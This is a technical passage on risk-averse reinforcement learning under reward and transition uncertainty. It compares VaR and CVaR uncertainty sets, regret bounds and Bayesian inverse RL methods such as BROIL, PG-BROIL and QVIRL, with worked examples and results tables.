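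### The soft-robust criterion

VaR ignores both the average return and the severity of the losses below the floor. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, propose to maximize

(1 − λ) · mean return + λ · CVaR of the return,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. (The soft-robust method in the 2023 experiments corresponds to λ = 0.) This criterion also applies to the whole return under a static model, so it has no Bellman equation and remains NP-hard.

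They rewrite the criterion as a game in which an opponent changes the probabilities of the posterior draws to minimize the average return. The opponent must keep each probability between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/δ times its original value. With 100 equally likely draws, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the opponent gives each of the 30 draws with the lowest returns a probability of about 2.2% and each of the other 70 a probability of 0.5%.

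For small problems, an integer program finds the best deterministic policy. For larger ones, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik make two approximations. They replace the weighted average of the returns with the return of the weighted-average model, and then let the opponent choose different weights in each state, which gives a rectangular robust MDP.

The second approximation can only lower the value, and it leaves the value unchanged if the same models are bad in every state. The chain of independent steps is the opposite case, because a model that is bad at one step is no more likely than others to be bad at the next. The first approximation can err in either direction. In the two-state example, it lowers the mean return from 1.386 to 1.333. It raises the mean return if a reward of 1 requires two successes with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is uniform between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting,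 the true mean return is then 1/6, while the average model gives 1/4. The robust MDP's value therefore estimates the soft-robust criterion but isn't a guaranteed lower bound on it.

In a pest control problem with 51 states and five actions, the soft-robust policies balanced mean and worst-case return better than policies from credible regions or RSVF. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older methods have no setting for this balance and the experimenters imitated one by shrinking those methods' ambiguity sets. In a second test, on simulated chemotherapy, raising λ improved the worst-case return on the 100 training models, but not consistently on 50 new ones. The test score depends on only five of the new models, because CVaR is taken over the worst tenth.

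### Sets that link the states

A robust MDP can avoid the loss in the chain if its ambiguity set isn't rectangular. A rectangular set lets each of the T steps fall short by zσ, for a total of zσT. If the steps instead share a single budget, so that the squares of their shortfalls add up to at most z²σ², the worst case is an equal shortfall of zσ/√T at each step. The total is then zσ√T, exactly the amount that the VaR of the return subtracts. With 25 steps and δ = 0.05, the shared-budget set contains the true model with probability less than one in 10 million.

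However, Benyamine and colleagues cite a proof that policy evaluation in a robust MDP has a general Bellman equation only if the ambiguity set is at least s-rectangular, which rules out links between states. Some sets that link states remain tractable under extra assumptions, such as that a few common factors drive all the transition probabilities.

The shared budget is exact in the chain because the return is a sum of Gaussian step values. When the system revisits states or the probabilities of successive steps multiply, a set with the same budget may give too high a guaranteed return, as in the earlier example with the return pq. Uncertain rewards do not cause this problem, because the return is linear in them even when the system revisits states.

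## What a tight set means when the reward is uncertain

A planner who knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only of the rewards can bound the return of the whole run without a Bellman equation. This happens whenever the reward function has to describe what somebody wants. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a planner can observe state transitions but usually can't observe a reward function and has to get it from the user. People find it extremely hard to express the strength of their preferences in exact numbers.

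A posterior over reward functions may come from sources such as experience with earlier tasks, expert demonstrations, or a rough reward function that a person wrote as a stand-in for the real one (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*).

### One quantile for the whole run

When the transitions are known, a policy with occupancy vector x has return x · r, which is a single linear function of the reward vector r no matter how long the run lasts or how often the system revisits a state.

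A single quantile therefore covers the whole run, and the planner can assign the entire failure probability δ to it instead of dividing δ among the states. The set also doesn't need to be rectangular, because the planner can minimize x · r over the whole set at once. Brown and colleagues note that their optimization problems are tractable without rectangularity.

The difference is already large with two rewards. In the earlier example with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the rewards were independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A rectangular set built with the union bound allows each reward a failure probability of 0.025, which puts its worst case 1.96 standard deviations below the mean and gives every policy a guaranteed return of 0.2. For the policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2, the exact 95% lower bound on the return is 4.18.

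### An ellipsoid that serves every policy

For a Gaussian posterior, the cone program of Delage and Mannor maximizes the mean return minus z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 at δ = 0.05. As the earlier Gaussian calculation showed, this floor is the worst return over an ellipsoid around the mean with a radius of z posterior standard deviations. The ellipsoid doesn't depend on x, so it gives the exact floor for every policy. The planner can therefore build it before finding the best policy, without RSVF's loop of guessing a value function and testing it.

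Applying the ellipsoid to occupancy vectors is an inference from Gupta's theorem, not a result in his paper. The table shows how likely the ellipsoid is to contain the true reward vector at δ = 0.05.

| Uncertain rewards | Probability that the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 contains the true reward | Radius of a 95% credible ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.45 |
| 4 | 39% | 3.08 |
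| 10 | 1.2% | 4.28 |

Suppose the state in the example has ten actions instead of two, with the same mean and standard deviation for each reward. If the policy uses all ten equally, its return has mean 10 and standard deviation 1.58. The smaller ellipsoid gives a lower bound of 7.40 on the return, which holds with 95% probability. The credible ellipsoid gives a lower bound of only 3.23.

### Why the set is not a list of plausible rewards

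In ten dimensions, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives the correct lower bound even though it excludes almost 99% of the posterior, so it does not describe the range of values the reward might take.

Each reward in the set ranges over its own 90% interval, which looks reasonable for a single reward, but the set restricts how the rewards can combine. No member has three or more rewards that are each at least one standard deviation from their means, because three such errors put the vector at least √3, or about 1.73, from the centre, which is outside the set. Under the posterior, there is about a 66% probability that at least three of the ten rewards are that far off.

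A set can exclude every possible reward vector and still be safe. Suppose each of the ten rewards is either one standard deviation above its mean or one below, independently and with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, an ellipsoid of radius √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 2.45 at δ = 0.05, gives each policy a lower bound on its return that holds with at least 95% probability. But each of the 1,024 possible reward vectors lies √10, or 3.16, from the centre, so none of them is in the set.

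Sets that produce the same floors can also differ in their probability of containing the true reward. In the two-action example, the planner needs floors only for occupancy vectors, whose entries are never negative. The arc of the ellipse's boundary where both rewards are at or below their means alone produces all of those floors, yet it has posterior probability zero. The planner can also enlarge the ellipse by adding every reward vector at least as high in both entries as some vector already in it. This leaves every policy's floor unchanged and raises the posterior probability from 74% to 89%. No larger set gives the exact floor for every policy, so no 95% credible region can, even with only two rewards.

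This matters if the planner wants to use the set for something besides the floor. Regan and Boutilier use a set of feasible reward functions to choose the next question for the user, such as whether a particular reward is at least b. That set has to represent what the planner doesn't yet know. The small ellipsoid would exclude nearly all the possibilities before the first question.

### Posteriors for which no single set is exact

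The worst return over a fixed set is concave in x because it is a minimum of linear functions of x. If a planner averages the occupancy vectors of two policies, the worst return of the resulting policy is therefore at least the average of their worst returns. One set can match VaR for all policies only if VaR is also concave in x. Gupta proves the corresponding result for all linear functions of the unknown quantities. He shows that a smallest set exists exactly when VaR is convex, which corresponds to concavity here because high values are bad in his convention.

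Gaussian posteriors pass this test, as do other posteriors that are symmetric about their mean and have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave). Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) report the underlying result, which requires δ < 1/2, in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. They also warn that the calculation can be hard even when the set is well-behaved. If the unknown vector is uniformly distributed over a box, no method can compute the failure probability to high accuracy in time polynomial in the number of unknowns and the number of digits required, unless P = NP.

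An invented example with a discrete posterior shows how VaR can fail the test. A planner makes a single choice among ten actions and considers ten reward functions equally likely. Under reward function i, action i gives −9 and each of the other nine actions gives 1. If the planner takes action i with probability xᵢ, the return under reward function i is

(1 − xᵢ) − 9xᵢ = 1 − 10xᵢ.

With δ = 0.1, the return may fall below the floor under one of the ten reward functions.

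| Policy | Returns under the ten reward functions | Floor at δ = 0.1 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | −9 once, 1 nine times | 1 | −9 |
| Even mixture of two actions | −4 twice, 1 eight times | −4 | −4 |
| Even mixture of all ten | 0 every time | 0 | 0 |

Each single action has a floor of 1, but choosing between two of them by coin toss lowers the floor to −4. The coin toss makes the bad outcome less severe, but the bad outcome then occurs under two reward functions, and δ covers only one of them.

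No set of reward vectors can reproduce these floors. If every action had a worst return of 1, the coin toss would also be worth at least 1 under every vector in the set. But a set that is safe for the coin toss must contain a vector that gives the two actions an average of −4 or less, so at least one of them has a worst return of −4 or less. This applies to every pair, so a closed set that is safe for all policies can guarantee more than −4 for at most one of the ten actions.

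The planner can choose which action that is. For example, one set contains only the reward vector with 1 for the first action and −9 for the others. A policy's worst return over this set is 10x₁ − 9, which is never above its VaR. For the policy that always takes the first action, both equal 1. The set is therefore safe for every policy and exact for one, although its only reward vector has a posterior probability of zero. Nine other sets do the same for the other actions, which is why there is no smallest safe set.

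If a planner has only a mean and a covariance matrix, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality replaces z with √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 4.36 at δ = 0.05. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* shows that the problem is still a second-order cone program. The Gaussian credible ellipsoid with ten rewards has a similar radius, 4.28, so a planner who used it would get a floor that holds with at least 94.8% probability under any posterior with the same mean and covariance.

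With samples from the posterior, the planner can instead require the floor to hold for every sampled reward vector, which is a worst case over the samples. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a formula for the number of samples needed. For a problem with 200 decision variables, it gives 285,063 samples for 99% confidence that the floor fails with probability at most 0.01. The number grows in proportion to the number of variables, which in an MDP is roughly the number of state-action pairs.

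### The set behind CVaR

Unlike VaR, CVaR always corresponds to a single convex set. Suppose the posterior gives reward vectors r₁, …, r_N the probabilities p₁, …, p_N. An opponent may change these to new probabilities q₁, …, q_N, subject to

0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/δ and Σ qᵢ = 1.

To minimize the average return, the opponent gives the reward vector with the lowest return as much probability as the limit allows, then moves to the next lowest, and stops when the probabilities add up to one. By then the opponent has used exactly the worst δ share of the posterior, so the resulting average is the CVaR. Since the return is linear in r,

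Σ qᵢ (x · rᵢ) = x · (Σ qᵢ rᵢ),

and CVaR is therefore the worst return over the set

{ Σ qᵢ rᵢ : 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/δ, Σ qᵢ = 1 }.

The tight set consists of the mean reward vectors of reweighted posteriors. The limits on q don't depend on the policy, so the set is the same for every x. A similar set exists for uncertain transitions, but it applies to the value of one step rather than to the whole return.

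This set also leaves out plausible rewards. With 100 equally likely samples and δ = 0.05, no sample can have a weight above one fifth, so the corners of the set are averages of five samples, and a sample that is extreme in any direction lies outside. For a Gaussian posterior, the set is an ellipsoid of radius 2.06 at δ = 0.05. With ten rewards, it contains the true reward with probability 6.5%, compared with 1.2% for the VaR ellipsoid.

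The same correspondence holds for the wider family of coherent risk measures. A risk measure is coherent if it never falls when the return rises, shifts and scales with the return, and is never lower for the sum of two returns than the sum of its values for each. VaR fails the last condition. According to *Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization*, a coherent risk measure together with the range of possible parameters is equivalent to an explicit uncertainty set. The paper therefore proposes deriving the set from the decision-maker's attitude to risk. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent measure to the posterior of an MDP and writes it as a worst case over a "risk envelope", a set of allowed reweightings.

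CVaR is also the best substitute for VaR within a certain class of bounds. Nemirovski and Shapiro start from the shortfall F = y − x · r, which is positive when the return misses a promised figure y. They take a nonnegative, nondecreasing, convex function ψ that equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 for positive arguments. For any t > 0,

Pr(F > 0) ≤ E[ ψ(F/t) ],

because ψ is at least 1 whenever the promise fails. The lower ψ is, the tighter the bound, and every useful choice of ψ lies on or above a function of the form max(1 + aF, 0) with a > 0. Choosing that function and the best t turns the condition that the bound be at most δ into the condition that the CVaR of the return be at least y. The result covers only bounds of this type. For a Gaussian posterior, the VaR ellipsoid is smaller and still exact.

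Ease of estimation can be a reason to prefer VaR to CVaR. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* tests a planner who has 1,000 samples of each reward and must choose between two actions, one of which is better by a fixed amount. The rewards follow Student's t-distributions with two, three or four degrees of freedom, which all produce frequent extreme values. The planner identified the better action more reliably by comparing estimated VaRs than estimated CVaRs, and the advantage grew as the tails became heavier. The size of the few most extreme samples affects an estimate of CVaR but not an estimate of VaR, which depends only on where the cut-off falls.

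### What the planner chooses in the ten-reward example

At δ = 0.1, a planner who maximizes VaR takes any single action and reports a floor of 1, while one who maximizes CVaR spreads the choice evenly over all ten actions and gets a value of 0. Each weight can be as large as 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the opponent can put all the probability on one reward function, and CVaR equals the full worst case.

Every policy has a posterior mean return of 0, since each action has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the mean return gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. The planners differ only about whether a 90% chance of 1 is worth a 10% chance of −9.

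The answer under VaR is very sensitive to δ. If δ drops from 0.10 to 0.09, the floor of a single action falls from 1 to −9 and the even mixture becomes the best choice. CVaR changes smoothly. For δ of 0.1 or more, the CVaR of a single action is 1 − 1/δ, which is −9 at δ = 0.1 and −4 at δ = 0.2. It stays below 0 until δ reaches 1, so the even mixture is better under CVaR at every δ below 1.

If the bad return were −900 instead of −9, the VaR of a single action would still be 1, but every policy would have a mean return of −89.1.

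### Leaving out the rewards that condemn a policy

Someone affected by the planner's choice might object to the set that certifies the first action, because it contains no reward vector under which that action does badly, even though the posterior assigns 10% probability to one. A set fitted to a policy can omit exactly the hypotheses under which that policy does badly.

Any set that certifies a floor of 1 for the first action must omit the reward function under which that action returns −9, because the floor is the worst return over the set. By choosing δ = 0.1, the planner accepts a floor that fails under one of the ten reward functions, so the omission results from that choice rather than from how the set was built.

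A credible region with the same confidence can have the same gap. A 90% region needs to contain only nine of the ten reward functions, so it may leave out the first. A planner who optimizes against the other nine will take the first action, since it is the only policy that returns 1 under all of them. A ball around the mean reward would not leave out the first reward function, but only because all ten are equally far from the mean. The ball must include all of them or none, so a ball that meets the 90% requirement has 100% confidence.

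This reply addresses how often the floor fails, but not how badly. Maximizing VaR favours policies whose losses are concentrated in the share of the posterior that δ allows the planner to ignore. A policy chosen for other reasons might also miss its floor 10% of the time, but its failures need not be so severe. In the ten-reward example, the chosen action falls 10 below its floor when it fails.

How much this matters depends on the tail of the posterior. With Gaussian rewards and δ = 0.05, returns that fall below their floor do so by an average of only 0.42 standard deviations, the difference between the radii of 2.06 and 1.645. The objection is weak in that case, but much stronger when a few unlikely reward functions make a policy disastrous. A planner worried about this can address the neglected losses directly by lowering δ or maximizing CVaR. Replacing the fitted set with a credible region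 at the same δ may not change the decision.

### Regret against the best policy

So far the planner has wanted a guarantee on the return itself. If one possible reward function gives every policy −100, however, that reward function can determine the worst case even though the planner can do nothing about it. Regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one for the same reward function:

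regret(x, r) = max over g of g · r − x · r,

where g ranges over the occupancy vectors of all policies. Regan and Boutilier look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set of feasible rewards. They argue that this is more intuitive than maximizing the worst return, because a policy incurs a penalty under a reward function only if some other policy does better under it.

Regret is harder to bound with a small set. The first term of the regret is a maximum of linear functions of r, so regret is convex in r. Requiring regret to be at most y therefore gives a constraint that is convex in r, but Gupta's theorem about small sets requires a concave one.

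The ten-reward example shows that a small set can give a policy's exact return but the wrong regret. Suppose the set contains only the mean reward vector, which gives every action 0. The even mixture then has a return of 0, which is correct under all ten reward functions. Its regret over this set is also 0, but its true regret is always 1, because nine of the actions return 1 under each reward function.

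With the Gaussian posterior, the error is a matter of degree. In the state with ten actions and independent rewards, a policy that uses all the actions equally has a regret of ten times the gap between the highest reward and the average reward. Its worst regret over the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 is 7.8. The calculation below compares this with the other possible bounds. It extends the example and does not come from a published source.

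| Basis of the regret bound | Radius | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid that is exact for returns | 1.645 | 7.8 |
| Approximate 95% quantile of regret | 2.58 | 12.2 |
| 95% credible ellipsoid | 4.28 | 20.3 |

Each action has a 5% chance of beating the policy by more than 7.8. The true regret compares the policy with whichever of the ten actions turns out best, so it exceeds 7.8 if any one of them beats the policy by more than that. The probability of this is more than 40%.

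The credible ellipsoid is still larger than necessary for a regret guarantee. Gupta's proof that the reduction in size disappears used a particular quadratic constraint, and bounding regret is less demanding. For every reward function, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the planner needs to compare x only with the K deterministic policies. A union bound over these policies, instead of over states, shows that a radius of √(2 ln(K/δ)) is enough. With 30 states and 30 actions, K is 30³⁰ and the radius is about 14.5, compared with 31.2 for the 95% credible ellipsoid and 1.645 for a guarantee on the return.

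Convexity also makes the optimization harder. If the feasible rewards form a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, the worst regret occurs at one of its corners. A polytope given by separate upper and lower bounds on 900 rewards has 2⁹⁰⁰ corners, far too many to check. Regan and Boutilier explain that dynamic programming doesn't help, because it would let the opponent choose new rewards at every stage. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses the same formulation, with the feasible rewards in a bounded polytope.

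Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between two problems. The first is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a short list of reward functions and rival policies. The second finds the reward function and rival policy that cause this policy the most regret over the full set. If that regret is higher than the value from the first problem, the pair joins the list and the process repeats. Otherwise the policy is optimal. The second problem takes more computation because it is a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for every state and action. They found that relaxing those variables gave nearly optimal answers in practice, but the relaxation gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret, which can't serve as a guarantee.

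If the ambiguity set is a short list of candidates, finding the worst regret doesn't require a search for corners. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a finite set of MDPs, which may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards, so a policy's worst regret is the largest of finitely many numbers. In the ten-reward example, the worst regret is 10 for a single action and 1 for the even mixture.

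### Regret against a fixed baseline

The convexity comes entirely from letting the rival policy depend on the reward function. If the planner compares x with one baseline policy b, chosen in advance, the regret is

(b − x) · r,

which is linear in r. Brown and colleagues use this form in their method, with an expert's demonstrated behaviour as the baseline. Gupta's condition holds again, and the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives the exact 95% bound for a Gaussian posterior.

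Suppose the baseline in the ten-action example always takes the first action. The bound on the even mixture's regret is again 7.8, and this time it holds with 95% probability.

The entries of b − x can be positive or negative, so an opponent who wants to make the policy look bad against the baseline will raise the rewards of actions that the baseline uses more often than the policy does. The enlarged ellipse from the two-action example gave exact floors for returns, but it doesn't work for this comparison because it lets the opponent raise the baseline's reward without limit. The original ellipse bounds rewards both above and below, so it remains exact for the comparison.

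## Methods that optimize against a posterior over rewards

A person may be able to demonstrate a task without being able to write down its reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, turns demonstrations into a posterior over reward functions. It assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes less often when they lose more return. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards under a candidate reward function, and β measures the demonstrator's reliability. With β = 10, an action whose return is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 100 it is about 22,000 times as likely. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the candidate, which Bayes' theorem combines with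 a prior. The posterior usually has no simple formula, so the planner samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Most methods reduce the number of unknowns by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as types of terrain. People's preferences between pairs of trajectories can replace the demonstrations.

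### Planning for the mean or the worst reward

The simplest way to use a posterior over rewards is to plan for its mean. Because the return is linear in the reward, the policy with the best average return over the posterior is the best policy for the mean reward vector, so the planner can find it by solving one ordinary MDP. This method ignores how badly the policy might do under the less likely rewards.

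Other methods plan for the worst reward in a set. One of them is linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire published in 2008. Let μ be a policy's feature counts, the expected discounted number of times it encounters each feature, and let μ_E be the demonstrator's. In the version that Brown and colleagues tested, the opponent may choose any feature weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The policy's worst margin over the demonstrator is then

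min over w of (μ − μ_E) · w = −max over j of |μⱼ − μ_E,ⱼ|.

This score is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if the policy exactly matches the demonstrator's feature counts. A policy that finishes the task in fewer steps scores lower, because some allowed reward function makes the skipped steps valuable. The original LPAL avoids part of this problem by assuming that each feature is already known to be good or bad.

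### Bounding the loss of one policy

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to certify a policy without a set of rewards by bounding its policy loss, which is its regret against the best policy for the true reward. A fixed policy has one loss under each sampled reward function, so the planner can compute these losses, sort them and read off a quantile. A small set that gives exact bounds on returns can still fail for this regret.

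To allow for sampling error, Brown and Niekum take a slightly higher position in the sorted list. With N draws and 95% confidence in the estimate, the position is

k = N(1 − δ) + 1.645 √(Nδ(1 − δ)) − ½, rounded up.

For 1,000 draws and δ = 0.05, this is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. The formula treats the draws as independent, but successive draws from a random walk are correlated, so the margin should be somewhat wider.

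Doubling every reward doubles the loss but leaves the best policy unchanged, so the loss also needs a fixed scale. Brown and Niekum set one by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1. They tested the quantile bound in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight types of terrain and γ = 0.9, where no policy can lose more than 10. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of cases. An earlier bound based on Hoeffding's inequality gave 143 and 48, both above the largest possible loss. The Hoeffding bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what the quantile bound achieved with one.

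In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used the method to rank three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. The table compares the quantile bound with LPAL's worst case over all feature weights.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% quantile bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
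| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the right lane more than the demonstrator did. The car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the lanes account for the largest difference in feature counts. The quantile bound ranks all three policies correctly. But the worst case covers every possible weight vector, including those the demonstration makes unlikely. The result therefore shows the benefit of using a posterior, which a credible region would also use.

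Later work uses the same bound to guide how demonstrations are collected. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the queries that should most reduce the VaR of the policy loss, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses VaR bounds to determine when the robot has enough demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum also improved a policy by changing its action in one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99% bound. A search like this can stop at a local optimum. If it uses the same draws throughout, the final bound is also too optimistic, so the planner should recompute it with new draws.

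### BROIL

Optimizing VaR exactly is NP-hard, so Brown and colleagues used CVaR in their 2020 method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL). It chooses the policy that maximizes

λ · mean of ψ + (1 − λ) · CVaR of ψ,

where ψ is either the policy's return, x · r, or its margin over the demonstrator, (x − x_E) · r. As before, x is the policy's occupancy vector, and x_E is the demonstrator's. The weight λ is on the mean here, whereas in the soft-robust criterion of Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik it is on the CVaR.

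To turn this into a linear program, let the posterior consist of N draws with probabilities pᵢ, and let ψᵢ be the value of ψ under draw i. Then

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/δ) Σ pᵢ max(σ − ψᵢ, 0) ].

Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the second term by the same amount times the share of the posterior below σ, divided by δ. The best σ is therefore the point where this share reaches δ, which is the VaR, and the expression then equals the average of the worst δ share. Replacing each inner maximum with a variable zᵢ gives the program

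maximize λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)( σ − (1/δ) Σ pᵢzᵢ )

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the flow constraints on x.

Every ψᵢ is linear in x, so the problem is a linear program, and a solver can find its global optimum in polynomial time. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the sum of the zᵢ, which would make the problem unbounded.) For a grid with 3,600 states, solving it took about two minutes on a laptop once the draws were available. Apart from sampling error, the planner can guarantee performance of at least the optimal CVaR with posterior probability 1 − δ.

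At λ = 1, the two choices of ψ lead to the same policy because the demonstrator's mean return is a constant, but they differ when the objective includes the CVaR. If the policy and the demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight cancels out of the margin. Using the margin therefore encourages the policy to imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain, but lets it depart from the demonstration where the posterior is narrow.

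Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a machine replacement problem with four stages of ageing, two actions and no demonstrations. Under the prior, the cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a longer tail as the machine aged. They used 2,000 draws and δ = 0.01, so the CVaR was the average over the worst 20 draws. The best policy never replaced parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and randomized in the second and third. With intermediate values of λ, average return was slightly lower and CVaR was much better.

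The second experiment compares BROIL with max-min planning, mean-reward planning and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping the actions as random as possible. A grid has white cells, red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. In the only demonstration, the agent reaches the exit using only white cells and never visits the top right, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set δ = 0.05.

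| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mean reward (BROIL with λ = 1) | Takes the shortcut through red cells |
| LPAL (max-min) | Avoids red cells, but often fails to reach the exit quickly |
| Maximum entropy | Sometimes crosses red cells and sometimes moves away from the exit |
| BROIL on the return, λ = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL on the margin, λ = 0 | Avoids red cells completely |

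The LPAL policy wanders because it is optimized to match the demonstrator's feature counts, even from states where a different path makes more sense. The policy from BROIL applied to the return crosses one red cell because white cells may also have negative rewards, so a long detour over them could be worse.

Brown and colleagues scored the policies by their margins over the demonstrator across the posterior, and BROIL scored higher than LPAL and maximum entropy on both the mean and the CVaR. This result was certain in advance because BROIL maximizes weighted sums of these two scores under the same posterior, and both scores are concave in x, so for any competing policy some BROIL policy does at least as well on both. The experiment had no true reward function to check the policies against. The behaviour in the table is more useful evidence than these scores.

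### Policy gradients

The linear program requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements by adjusting the parameters of a policy, such as a neural network, through gradient ascent. Each update of their method, PG-BROIL, has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
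2. Estimate the policy's return vᵢ under every sampled reward function, and find the best σ in the CVaR formula.
3. Give reward function i the weight pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/δ) if vᵢ ≤ σ, and pᵢλ otherwise.
4. Make each recorded action more or less likely in proportion to its weighted advantage, Σ (weight of i) · Aᵢ(s, a).

The advantage Aᵢ(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s under reward function i. All the reward functions share the same trajectories, so adding reward functions requires more computation but no further interaction with the environment.

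Javed and colleagues first gave the planner a known distribution over rewards in three control problems. In one, a robot moves toward a goal and can save time by crossing a gray region. The payoff for being in that region is −500 or −40 with probability 5% each, and otherwise 0, 40 or 50, with an overall mean of +5. (The printed reward formula subtracts this payoff, but the discussion makes sense only if it is added.) The robot drove straight through the region at high λ and went around it at low λ. But the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. The true optimum at λ = 0 has the highest CVaR by definition, so the training must have failed to find it. Javed and colleagues attribute this instability to the abrupt change in weights at σ.

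They then inferred posteriors from preferences between demonstrations, which were either simulated or given by people. In the TrashBot problem, a robot sees only three comparisons and should then collect trash while staying out of a gray border. In the Reacher problem, a robot arm should reach a target without entering a region of unknown value that it never entered in the demonstrations. The table gives averages per episode.

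| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray border | Steps at Reacher target | Steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

These scores measure success at the intended task, so PG-BROIL was not guaranteed to score highest. In TrashBot, the mean reward gives about the same weight to staying in the white area as to collecting trash, so the robot gains little by collecting any. Many of the sampled reward functions penalize the white area, and the robot can do well under those only by picking up trash. PG-BROIL also scored highest in the video game Boxing, with an average of 23.9, while none of the other five methods exceeded 1.7.

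For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried, which favours their method. Reacher and Boxing used only three training runs each, and the difference in steps at the Reacher target is small compared with its standard deviation of about 60. In another TrashBot result, given in the appendix, the robot collects 9.2 pieces of trash but spends 2.0 steps in the gray border, so the evidence for better collection is stronger than the evidence for better avoidance.

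The posterior in these experiments had only 20 draws, so at δ = 0.05 the CVaR in TrashBot was the return under the worst draw. With λ = 0.8, that draw had a weight of 24% and each of the others had 4%. The policy that outperformed mean-reward planning was therefore optimized for a mixture of the mean and the worst case over 20 plausible rewards.

### Work of 2025 and 2026

Sampling the posterior was for years the main obstacle to using these methods in large problems, because each step of the random walk requires solving an MDP. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the optimal values Q\*. The Bellman equation then gives the rewards directly:

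r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ].

The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the QVIRL method approximates it with a Gaussian that has nearly the same mean and variance. QVIRL can learn from raw screen images in Atari games. Its scores in Pong and Space Invaders were close to those of a leading imitation method that estimates a single reward function.

Bajgar and colleagues compared mean-reward and CVaR planning in 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations each, using δ = 0.1. They planned with QVIRL's posterior, an accurate posterior from Monte Carlo sampling, and the posterior from AVRIL, an earlier approximate method. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward.

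| Posterior used for planning | Objective | Return under true reward | Mean under accurate posterior | CVaR under accurate posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

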